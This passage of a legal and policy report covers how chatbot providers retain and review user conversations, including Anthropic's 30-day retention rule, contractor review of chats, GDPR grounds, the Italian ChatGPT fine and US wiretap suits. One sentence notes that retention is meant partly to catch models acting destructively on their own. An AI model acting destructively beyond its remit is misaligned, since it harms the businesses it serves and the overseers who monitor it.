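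The four workers said that unredacted personal data were more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other technology companies. Four people are too few to show how common such data were across all of Meta's projects, and their comparison would depend on which jobs they had taken for other clients. Meta told Fortune that it limits what personal information contractors see and has rules on how to handle it, but that contractors on projects to personalise its AI may access certain personal information.

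The two cases suggest that personalisation makes it harder to keep reviewers from learning about users. A reviewer can judge a general answer on alcohol and antidepressants without knowing who asked, but needs some information about the person to judge whether a chatbot has tailored its answer well. As chatbots remember more about users, providers will have more reason to show that information to reviewers.

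Human review of user conversations is older than these chatbots. Smith recalls reports from 2019 that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive recordings from its voice assistant Siri, and similar reports about Amazon's Alexa.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Business customers have generally had more control over retention. Before June 2026, some had zero data retention with Anthropic for every model they used. That changed with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first of what Anthropic calls its Mythos-class models. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology.

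From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30-day retention of every prompt and reply for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including when customers reached them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and had no opt-out. Customers could still use older models without retention, or allow retention in one workspace (a separate area of their account) and keep zero retention in the others. Nothing changed for consumer accounts because Anthropic already stored their chats.

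The main reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later gave a reason closer to the customers' own interests. Attackers sometimes use credentials stolen from a business, which is hard to notice without a record of the account's normal traffic. Anthropic also wanted to detect models acting destructively on their own.

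The company wrote in a risk report quoted by Axios that the retention rule could harm its business, especially if competitors did not do the same, but that it believed retention was essential.

Anthropic paired the rule with limits on who could read the data. At launch it promised to use the data only for safety, and not to train new Claude models. It has since changed how its help page, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, describes the safeguards.

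| | June 2026 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read the data | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Only through a controlled path, "for example" after an automated flag for potential harm |
| Who may read them | A small set of approved reviewers | The same |
| Record of access | A log that reviewers cannot alter | The same |
| Copying | Software prevents export, copying and downloading | No mention |
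| Reasons to keep data beyond 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal requirement | An automated flag or a legal requirement |

The last change could matter most, because an investigation suggests that a person has found a reason to look further, whereas an automated flag may be a false alarm. The new wording does not prove that Anthropic's practice has changed. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, still refers to a safety investigation and describes 30 days as a minimum. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged prompts and replies for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention.

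### How customers reacted, and what changed

In lebovic's thread on the forum Hacker News, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one commenter objected that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases". The commenter added that for a programmer using an AI agent, "all traffic" could mean the entire codebase.

According to Anthropic, many large business customers accepted the security argument, but some must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Adding another company that stores their data can also mean notifying all their own customers and revising contracts. A promise that Anthropic's staff would rarely look at the data did not solve these problems, because Anthropic would still store it.

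Competition added to the pressure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the rule a "big unforced error" because OpenAI and other rivals had kept zero data retention. It also quoted Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, who guessed that Anthropic would see the effect in its revenue and change the policy.

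On 19 August, OpenAI announced a different approach to the same problem. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated software looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, but its staff cannot read the conversation. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can choose to share the relevant text.

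CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic changed its policy less than three months after the rule took effect. Anthropic developed the new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, through discussions with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses recent traffic there and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on the new Fable models.

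The public beta opened in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the warnings contain no prompts or replies, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the stored conversations. Anthropic does not use these conversations to train models or classifiers. This protects customers, but Anthropic cannot use the text of confirmed attacks in these logs to improve its detection, which it does elsewhere.

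Thirty-day retention remains the default for Mythos-class models, so CX Today's headline overstates the change. Anthropic applied this default to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and only eligible organisations can use the alternatives. The company may change or withdraw the temporary zero-retention offer, for example in response to misuse.

Customers with a zero data retention arrangement still have to check which features they use, because some features store data. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days and data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days. Uploaded files normally remain until the customer deletes them or they expire, so the arrangement does not cover them. The software usually does not block these features, so an employee could send confidential text outside the arrangement without noticing.

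## On what legal ground may a provider keep and review conversations in Europe?

Most of the retention periods and review practices described so far are the providers' own choices. In Europe, the GDPR also requires a legal ground for each purpose. Storing Agathe's conversation, scoring it for signs of self-harm, showing it to a contractor and training on it all count as processing personal data, and a ground that covers one of these uses may not cover the others.

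The provider must choose its legal ground before it starts keeping or reviewing conversations, and must be able to prove that it did. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, has published the most detailed guidance on how this applies to AI. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) guides those authorities but does not bind the courts. The opinion confirms that the law does not rank the six grounds.

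### Which ground fits which purpose?

Consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and users must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. It also requires a clear action by the user, so a training switch that is on by default is not consent. If OpenAI asked Agathe to switch training on and she did, it would have a sound legal ground for using what she writes about herself. Consent is not a workable ground for preventing misuse, because a fraudster would refuse it.

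The contract ground covers processing that is necessary to give users the service they signed up for. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about how Facebook's owner combined data on its users, the EU's Court of Justice held that processing is necessary only if it is objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract and there is no workable, less intrusive alternative. Sending Agathe's question to the model passes this test, but training on her conversation does not, because ChatGPT can answer her without that training.

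Italy's data-protection authority had already taken this view of ChatGPT. In April 2023, it ordered OpenAI to remove every reference to the contract as its ground for training on users' data, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI could rely on either consent or legitimate interests instead, and it chose legitimate interests.

A legal obligation is a valid ground only if it comes from EU or member state law, so an American reporting duty is not enough by itself. This ground covers specific duties and gives no general permission to search conversations. The Court of Justice said in the Meta case that a private company cannot normally claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to fight crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business. The company would need a legal duty to share the data. OpenAI can still claim its own interest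 in keeping criminals off its service.

The two remaining grounds are protecting someone's life and carrying out a public task. Protecting life might justify alerting emergency services when a user is in immediate danger, but it would hardly justify scanning everyone's conversations in advance.

| Ground | Running the service | Preventing misuse | Improving the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Possible, but rarely needed | Unworkable | Suitable if the user actively agrees |
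| Contract | Best fit | Doubtful for broad monitoring | Unsuitable |
| Legal obligation | Rarely relevant | Only for specific duties | Unsuitable |
| Legitimate interests | Possible | Best fit, with limits | Possible, but contested |

### Legitimate interests and misuse

A provider that relies on legitimate interests has to pass three tests. It must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the provider's.

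The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. Preventing misuse easily meets these conditions. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, list preventing fraud and keeping networks and information secure as legitimate interests. For AI, the EDPB gives the similar examples of building a system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour and improving threat detection.

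But the recitals do not cover everything that providers call safety. The one on security covers threats such as malicious code and unauthorised access to networks, not a user asking a chatbot how to poison a relative. In such cases, the provider has to describe a different interest, such as protecting the possible victim. The GDPR allows this because the interest may belong to a third party.

The necessity test requires that the data actually help and that there be no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim. The EDPB writes of alternatives that would work "just as effectively". In a footnote, however, it quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the Court of Justice, who thought it enough for an alternative to "perform adequately" when he was discussing a central register of foreign nationals in Germany.

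The difference matters for monitoring logs. Suppose software that hides the text from staff, such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, catches somewhat less misuse than human review. A provider could defend having staff read consumers' chats under the stricter definition of an alternative, but would struggle to do so under the looser one.

An authority should also ask the question separately for each step. Running a classifier on Agathe's message, keeping the message for 30 days and letting an employee read it are three different intrusions. A provider that needs to store messages to detect attacks spread over many requests may not need an employee to read the messages.

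The last test weighs the provider's interest against the effects on people. The EDPB tells authorities to consider how revealing the data are, how many people they concern, whether those people include children or other vulnerable users, and what could happen to them. The scale of chatbot monitoring counts against the provider, which monitors every user to find a few offenders. The EDPB also warns that indiscriminate data collection for model development can create a sense of surveillance and lead people to censor themselves. That concern applies at least as much to scanning private conversations.

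But monitoring also benefits potential victims and some users. The EDPB accepts that using AI to identify harmful content can support people's right to mental integrity. The EDPB also lets authorities consider controls against phishing, disinformation and deepfakes when they assess a model's risks, so monitoring can count in a provider's favour.

Automated checks and human review of serious, well-supported flags should usually pass all three tests. Keeping the full text of everything a quick classifier flags is harder to justify, because the classifier raises many false alarms.

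When a provider processes data on the basis of legitimate interests, users may object for reasons relating to their own situation. The provider must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the user's interests. Preventing serious misuse could qualify, since a fraudster could otherwise end the monitoring by objecting.

### Legitimate interests and improving the model

Improving a chatbot can also be a legitimate interest, and the EDPB lists developing a conversational agent as an example. The Court of Justice was more sceptical in the Meta case. It did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's processing, its effect on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. It was especially doubtful where the user was a child.

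Providers can point out that Meta was combining Facebook accounts with data from other websites and apps, whereas Agathe typed her message directly into ChatGPT and knows that OpenAI received it. But her message is more intimate than most browsing data, and knowing that OpenAI received it doesn't mean she expects OpenAI to train on it.

To show necessity, the provider has to explain why it could not use synthetic conversations, chats from volunteers or less data. Williams and colleagues provide some evidence for using real conversations, since they forecast model failures more accurately from recent ChatGPT conversations than from volunteers' chats. But the volunteers' chats were still useful, and forecasting needs only a sample, so the result does not show that a provider must make every user's conversations available for training by default.

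The balance depends heavily on what users can reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, mentioning training in a privacy policy is not enough to make users reasonably expect it. The EDPB also distinguishes between using someone's data to adapt the service for that person and using it to change the service for everyone. Agathe may well expect ChatGPT to remember her antidepressant the next time she asks about alcohol, but she has less reason to expect her message to shape later answers to other people.

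A provider can improve its position with safeguards. The EDPB suggests these, among others:

- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones;
- leaving time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can exercise their rights;
- offering an unconditional opt-out before the processing starts;
- deleting data on request even where the law does not require it;
- publishing the assessment in which the provider weighed its interests against users' rights.

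A safeguard weighs in the provider's favor only if it goes beyond what the GDPR already requires. The opt-out is probably the most important such safeguard for chatbots, because it lets people refuse without giving a reason. An opt-out is harder to call unconditional if one click on thumbs-down cancels it for a whole conversation.

The EDPB leaves each authority to decide case by case. A provider that trains on ordinary conversations has a reasonable chance of passing if it filters the data, gives clear notice and offers a reliable opt-out. Without those safeguards, it would find it hard to answer the Court's doubts in the Meta case.

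### When a safety log becomes training data

Suppose a classifier flags Agathe's conversation for possible self-harm, a reviewer decides she is in no danger, and an engineer later wants to train a model on the conversation. If OpenAI collected the flagged copy only for safety, purpose limitation requires it to check whether the new use is compatible with the old one. The GDPR lists five things to consider: the link between the purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

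Using the conversation to teach the classifier that such messages are harmless is closely linked to the original purpose, and Agathe could benefit from fewer false alarms. Using it to make ChatGPT a more entertaining companion has almost no link to that purpose. Both uses involve information about her health, which counts against reuse.

Many useful projects serve both safety and product improvement. For example, training a chatbot to answer distressed users better makes it both safer and a better product. A provider that is allowed to use flagged chats for "safety" despite an opt-out has an incentive to define safety broadly. It should therefore have to specify which models it will train and for what purpose. The EDPB expects this kind of detail, including the type of model and its expected functions.

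A company can also declare several purposes at the start, as OpenAI does. It then does not need to treat training as an unexpected reuse. Each purpose still needs its own legal ground, and a vague label does not count as a specific purpose.

### Health and other sensitive disclosures

Information about Agathe's antidepressant and panic attacks is harder to process legally, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data and other special-category data unless an exception applies. The provider needs that exception in addition to an ordinary legal ground, and neither a contract nor legitimate interests is one of the exceptions.

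The exceptions fit chatbots poorly. Explicit consent is the most obvious one, but typing a question about medication is not clearly explicit consent to anything, let alone training. Agathe also cannot consent for her sister or former husband if she describes their health. The exception for data that someone has manifestly made public does not cover a private chat. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, and the one for protecting life applies only if the person is unable to consent.

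Under a strict reading, the prohibition covers almost any large store of conversations. The Court of Justice held in the Meta case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. This applies even if the company did not want the sensitive information or the information is incorrect. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court had also held that data count as sensitive if they reveal sensitive information indirectly, so a request for restaurants near a dialysis clinic could qualify.

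Opponents argue that this would make general-purpose chatbots nearly impossible to run lawfully, and that the legislators cannot have intended that. They cite a 2019 case about search engines, in which the Court applied Article 9 within the limits of the operator's responsibilities and capabilities. In practice, the operator had to act when someone asked it to remove a link. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne accepted a similar argument in interim proceedings over Meta's plan to train AI on public posts.

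That argument is weaker for private chats. A search engine finds pages that other people have published, while a chatbot provider receives the message directly from the user and can filter it before training. The filters make mistakes, but the provider can also exclude whole topics or ask for explicit consent.

Safety classifiers raise a further problem, even under the lenient reading. A provider that trains on general conversations might argue that it comes across health information only by accident. It cannot argue this about a classifier built to recognise suicidal users, because that classifier is meant to infer something about their mental health. The legal basis for such detection is therefore among the least certain, even though it is one of the most protective uses of conversation logs. The clearest solution would be a law that permits this detection and sets conditions for it.

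Logs of suspected crimes may also fall under Article 10, which permits the processing of data on criminal convictions and offences only under official control or when the law authorises it. Whether a fraud score counts as such data may depend on how specific the suspicion is.

### What users have to be told

Some providers warn users not to share confidential information, which can help cautious users but does not relieve the provider of its duties. In May 2024, an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT took the preliminary view that OpenAI could not make users responsible for compliance by writing into its terms that they answer for what they type. A company that offers a public chatbot has to assume that people will sooner or later enter personal data. The taskforce also wanted OpenAI to tell users clearly that it may train on their input. Christakis adds that a warning is not enough if the product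 keeps encouraging people to confide in it.

The information also has to be in the right place. OpenAI told the Italian authority, the Garante Privacy, that a pop-up had warned users since ChatGPT's launch that AI trainers might review their conversations to improve its systems, and pointed to two articles in its help centre. The Garante replied that the essential information belongs in the privacy policy and that other pages can only supplement it. It also found that "improving" or "developing" a service was too vague to tell users about training a generative AI model, since almost every online company claims to improve its services.

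In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice considered what organisations must tell people about who receives their data. An EU banking body had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Its privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The Court accepted that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. But the duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them.

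Constantin applies this to the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations, and concludes that OpenAI owed users the information even if the contractors could not work out who had written a prompt. That follows from the judgment, but OpenAI may still have complied with the law, because the GDPR allows a company to name categories of recipients instead of each firm. The remaining question is whether OpenAI's notices made it clear enough that the recipients included outside reviewers.

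### The Italian fine and what the courts did with it

The best-known European case about ChatGPT began in March 2023, when a software fault let some users see the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on nine conditions, including better information about training and an easy way to object to it. In November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023.

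| Amount | Breaches |
|---|---|
| €9 million | No proof of a legal ground before launch, inadequate privacy information and no age checks |
| €5.68 million | Failure to carry out a public information campaign as ordered |
| €0.32 million | Failure to report the data breach to the Italian authority |

The €9 million penalty, which Constantin attributes to processing without an adequate legal basis, also covered two other breaches. On the legal basis, the Garante Privacy found only that OpenAI could not prove it had identified one before it began processing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and completed the first draft of its legitimate interests assessment on 24 February 2023. The Garante left Ireland's authority to decide whether legitimate interests can justify the training.

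OpenAI appealed. In March 2025, the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision because it found that the wrong authority had made it.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. Ireland became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, while the Italian authority's case was still pending. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. The Tribunale di Roma disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion, and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland. It did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had committed the breaches.

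What happens next is uncertain. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a recognised base there. If Ireland cannot, no authority could. It also suggests that the Court of Justice may need to decide. The Garante Privacy describes the decision as "temporarily removed" from its website, and there are no known reports of an appeal.

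When the Italian court ruled, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Even so, Italy's 2023 ban led OpenAI to rewrite its privacy information and make it easier to opt out of training.

Italy has continued to fine chatbot companies. In 2025 it fined Luka, which runs the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for failing to identify a legal ground. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists inadequate privacy information, a late impact assessment and weak protection of minors among the reasons.

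### Changes in the EU and the UK

The Digital Omnibus, in which the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, also addresses two of the problems above. One new article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, but they would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests and give people an unconditional right to object. For providers that already offer a reliable opt-out, this would mostly put the EDPB's position into law.

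The other change would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. A company would have to take measures to avoid collecting special-category data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would have to prevent the data from appearing in the model's answers or reaching third parties. The exception would help a provider whose filter missed a mention of Agathe's antidepressant. It fits a self-harm classifier much less well, since the classifier is designed to detect sensitive information.

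The package is still under negotiation, so neither change is law and the final text may differ from the Commission's proposal.

The UK has already removed the balancing test for some purposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of these "recognised legitimate interests", in force since February 2026. The list includes detecting, investigating or preventing crime, and safeguarding children and adults at risk. A provider could rely on the crime interest to look for fraud in British users' conversations, and on the safeguarding interest to respond to a child in danger. It would still have to show that the processing is necessary.

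Improving a model is not on the British list, so training still requires the full three-step assessment. The list also does not remove the extra protection for health data, so a provider that scores British users for suicide risk needs a separate condition under the Data Protection Act 2018. That Act has one for safeguarding people at risk, which gives this kind of monitoring a clearer legal route in the UK than under the GDPR alone.

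## When does keeping or reusing conversations break consumer law?

A provider with a valid legal basis under the GDPR can still break consumer law. Consumer law doesn't require a company to justify each use of personal data, as the GDPR does, but it forbids misleading people or treating them unfairly. Consumer law matters most in the United States, which has no general federal privacy statute. A company there may usually train on its customers' chats unless it has told them it won't.

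### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that could affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

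Dana, a third invented user, lives in Sacramento and asks a chatbot about her debts. If the provider tells her that a delete button erases the conversation but keeps a copy for training, it has deceived her. If it lets any employee browse her chats without telling her, the FTC could call that unfair, because she cannot avoid something she doesn't know about. Monitoring for fraud would usually pass the unfairness test, since it protects other consumers and an automated check does little harm to most users. A provider may therefore keep misuse logs, as long as what it tells users about them is true.

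The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 of the FTC Act. The company must have broken a more specific rule or an earlier order. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, so they rely on state law.

### Changing the terms after collecting the data

In February 2024, the FTC pointed out that AI companies' easiest source of training data may be their own users, whom their existing policies promise to protect. It warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, 2024).

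The warning had no legal force of its own, but the FTC had been bringing such cases for twenty years. The first, according to FindLaw's *Website Privacy Policies*, was against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. Gateway rewrote its privacy policy so that the company could share customers' data, then applied the new terms to data it already held.

The FTC took action against the genetic-testing company Vitagene over new terms that the company had not yet acted on. In 2020, Vitagene expanded the range of businesses that might receive customers' data to include, for example, supermarket chains. The FTC alleged that it neither notified existing customers nor obtained their consent. Vitagene's original policy treated continued use of the service as acceptance of later changes, but that did not excuse the company, according to FTC guidance reposted by the business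 group EACCNY. The settlement requires "affirmative express consent" for future uses or disclosures of genetic data. The FTC explained that this rules out consent obtained through dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

Anthropic's September 2025 change looks safer by this standard, since users saw the new training setting when they accepted the terms. The change is weakest on old conversations, which can be used for training if the user adds even one line to them. X would be in a weaker position than Anthropic if it applied its January 2026 licence, which covers Grok chats "for any purpose", to conversations from before the licence took effect.

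### The Alexa recordings

The closest American precedent for chatbot logs is a 2023 case about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which stored what users said as audio and as a transcript. Amazon told users they could delete their recordings at any time. According to the FTC, Amazon deleted files in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use for product development. For at least a year, 30,000 employees could open users' recordings, although many had no business need to. Amazon also failed to delete location data fully, a problem it discovered in early 2018 and took until early 2022 to get under control.

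The FTC alleged that Amazon's promises about deletion were deceptive, and that its practices on deletion, retention and staff access were unfair. It also alleged that Amazon broke the rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) by keeping children's recordings indefinitely. Those recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. Amazon settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

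The children's rule allowed a penalty, and Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. According to the FTC, the order also bars Amazon from using recordings or location data to create or improve any data product once the customer has asked for deletion. Amazon had to delete children's inactive accounts and tell users about the case, but it did not have to rebuild Alexa without the recordings. In a case announced the same day, the FTC required Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, to delete algorithms developed from videos that staff had improperly viewed. For a chatbot provider, losing a model trained on millions of conversations could cost far more than $25 million.

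OpenAI's deletion process partly resembles Amazon's, because OpenAI keeps any copy of a deleted chat that it had already de-identified for training. OpenAI is in a better position than Amazon because it discloses this exception. But disclosure on a help page is a weak defence if the delete button gives ordinary users a different impression and they never see the page.

The comparison with Project Lily, in which contractors review chats for OpenAI, is looser. Many of Amazon's employees had no reason to open recordings, whereas OpenAI pays its contractors to read conversations. A case against OpenAI would therefore depend more on what it told users.

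### Companion chatbots and the states

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's operator and xAI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, process what users type, and use or share personal information from conversations. The FTC can order such studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so the inquiry does not imply that any of the seven broke the law.

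In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General (2026) sued several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. Eight more states, including Arizona and Kansas, filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints share large identical passages and that many of their claims resemble those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media.

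A private suit filed a day before the eight is more directly about conversation logs. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and used it to train its models. COPPA requires parental consent to collect data from children under 13, but it covers a service for the general public only if the company actually knows it is collecting a child's data. A classifier that estimates users' ages, which a provider might add for safety, could help prove that knowledge.

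### California's privacy act

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) comes closer to the GDPR than any federal law. A company must tell people what data it collects, why, and how long it keeps each kind or how it decides how long to keep it. It may keep the data only as long as is reasonably necessary for a purpose it has disclosed. But the company needs no legal ground for processing the data, and adults have no general right to stop it from training its own models on what they gave it. Their right to opt out mainly covers selling data or sharing it for targeted advertising.

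Dana can ask a provider to delete the personal information it collected from her. The provider may refuse if it reasonably needs the data for certain purposes, including "security and integrity". The Act's definition of this phrase covers detecting security incidents, resisting fraudulent or illegal actions, and protecting people's physical safety. A provider could use the exception to keep a conversation in which someone wrote phishing emails, and probably one in which someone seemed about to attack a neighbour.

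However, the exception covers only what is necessary and proportionate. It would be hard to use it to justify storing every false alarm for two years, and it does not allow a provider to train a more entertaining chatbot on the same text. A provider might rely on another exception, for internal uses that the consumer reasonably expects. That would be hard to argue for conversations about health, since most adults in the Consumer Reports survey did not accept training on such information.

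The classifier's scores may also remain after deletion. The right to deletion applies to information collected from the consumer, and a provider could argue that it produced the scores itself.

Californians can separately limit the use of sensitive information, such as details of their health or sexuality. The limit applies only if the company uses the information to infer characteristics about the person. Ordinary training on a chat that happens to mention an antidepressant might therefore be exempt, but a classifier that estimates suicide risk probably would not be, and the provider would need the exception for physical safety. For fraud, the regulations on sensitive information are narrower than the deletion exception because they refer to illegal actions directed at the business, so they may not cover someone who uses a chatbot to cheat a pensioner.

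The Act does not cover de-identified data if the company takes reasonable steps to keep the data de-identified and publicly commits not to re-identify anyone. OpenAI makes such a commitment.

The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce these rules. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches, so users who object to how a company reads or reuses their conversations have to sue under another law.

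### Is the AI company a party or an eavesdropper?

Many plaintiffs have sued under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 wiretap law that lets people claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss (Privacy World, 2025). One violation for each of a million users would come to $5 billion, which makes even a doubtful class action worth filing.

Section 631 bars outsiders from reading a message in transit without consent. The intended recipient of a message cannot wiretap its own conversation, and Inside Class Actions (2023) found that this was the most common reason courts dismissed claims over chat windows on shopping sites. The same reasoning protects OpenAI when Dana types into ChatGPT, because she is writing to OpenAI.

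Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, so it can apply even to a participant who records. But Dana can see her old chats in the app, so she would struggle to convince a court that she did not know the provider was recording them.

AI companies face more legal risk when they handle customer conversations for another business. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer called Domino's to order a pizza and reached an AI voice assistant made by ConverseNow. ConverseNow argued that it was an extension of Domino's. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston refused to dismiss the case, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

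Courts disagree about when such a supplier counts as an outsider. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes two tests. The "extension" test requires the plaintiff to allege that the supplier used the conversation for its own purposes, while the "capability" test requires only that the supplier could have done so. Judge Illston applied the capability test, as did the court in *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about Google's AI for call centres. According to Goodwin (2025), Google argued unsuccessfully that it had not trained its model on the calls.

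For any shop that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API, OpenAI's default of not training on business data is a good defence under the extension test but may be useless under the capability test. Zero data retention should help under both because a supplier can do little with text it no longer has, although its software must still read each message as it arrives.

Training is now a regular part of these complaints. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit by a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call "will be recorded". She alleges nobody told her that an AI company, SoundHound, was transcribing the call and would keep it to improve its models. To show that SoundHound was more than the restaurant's tool, she quotes its privacy policy, where it discloses that it uses conversations to improve its services.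 An honest disclosure that satisfies privacy law can therefore also be a wiretap plaintiff's best evidence.

Another suit concerns Granola, an AI notetaker that captures a meeting through the user's microphone and speakers. The other people in the meeting may not know it is there. The federal Wiretap Act normally allows recording with one participant's consent, but not if the purpose is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that breaking California's law counts as such a wrong.

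Companies have also won some of these cases. In a case about a retailer's website chat, the judge found no evidence that the supplier had read or tried to read messages in transit, according to Inside Class Actions (2026). Other cases fail because the plaintiff cannot show the concrete harm that federal courts require. The federal appeals court for the western states took a stricter view of such harm in *Popa v. Microsoft* in August 2025. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* describes that decision as a turn away from *Ambriz*. In July 2026, a court dismissed a complaint alleging that Google had switched on Gemini in Gmail without consent, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

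The plaintiff in *Couture v. OpenAI* alleges that tracking code in ChatGPT sent her queries to Meta and Google, according to PPC Land (2026). Her claim therefore avoids the rule about intended recipients. OpenAI replied in August 2026 with the usual defence, consent. It argued that she had accepted terms and a privacy policy that mention disclosure to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

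That defence works only if users had a fair chance to see the terms. The same month, a federal judge in California ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of xAI's terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The dispute was about where the case should be heard, but users could make the same argument about consent to data use.

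### The Project Lily lawsuit

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action on 16 September 2026, two days after 404 Media revealed Project Lily. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. The case has no reported rulings.

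The allegation of misleading users looks stronger than a wiretap claim would be. The contractors read conversations that OpenAI has already received and stored, so it would be hard to argue that they intercept messages in transit.

In court, OpenAI will probably cite its help page on human review and repeat its argument from *Couture* that users agreed to its terms. It could also cite the arbitration clause in its American terms, under which users give up class actions. The plaintiffs would then have to show that a reasonable user would not have understood from OpenAI's notices that people might read the chats. They could cite the worker who told Cox that users would not imagine this, but one person's opinion is weak evidence of what millions of users believe.

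The plaintiffs may also find it hard to prove that the practice affected them. If a court wants evidence that someone read these two users' conversations, the plaintiffs may need OpenAI's records. They could instead argue that a false impression led them to pay for a subscription or confide in ChatGPT. That argument would not require proof that contractors read their chats.

### Misleading omissions and unfair terms in Europe

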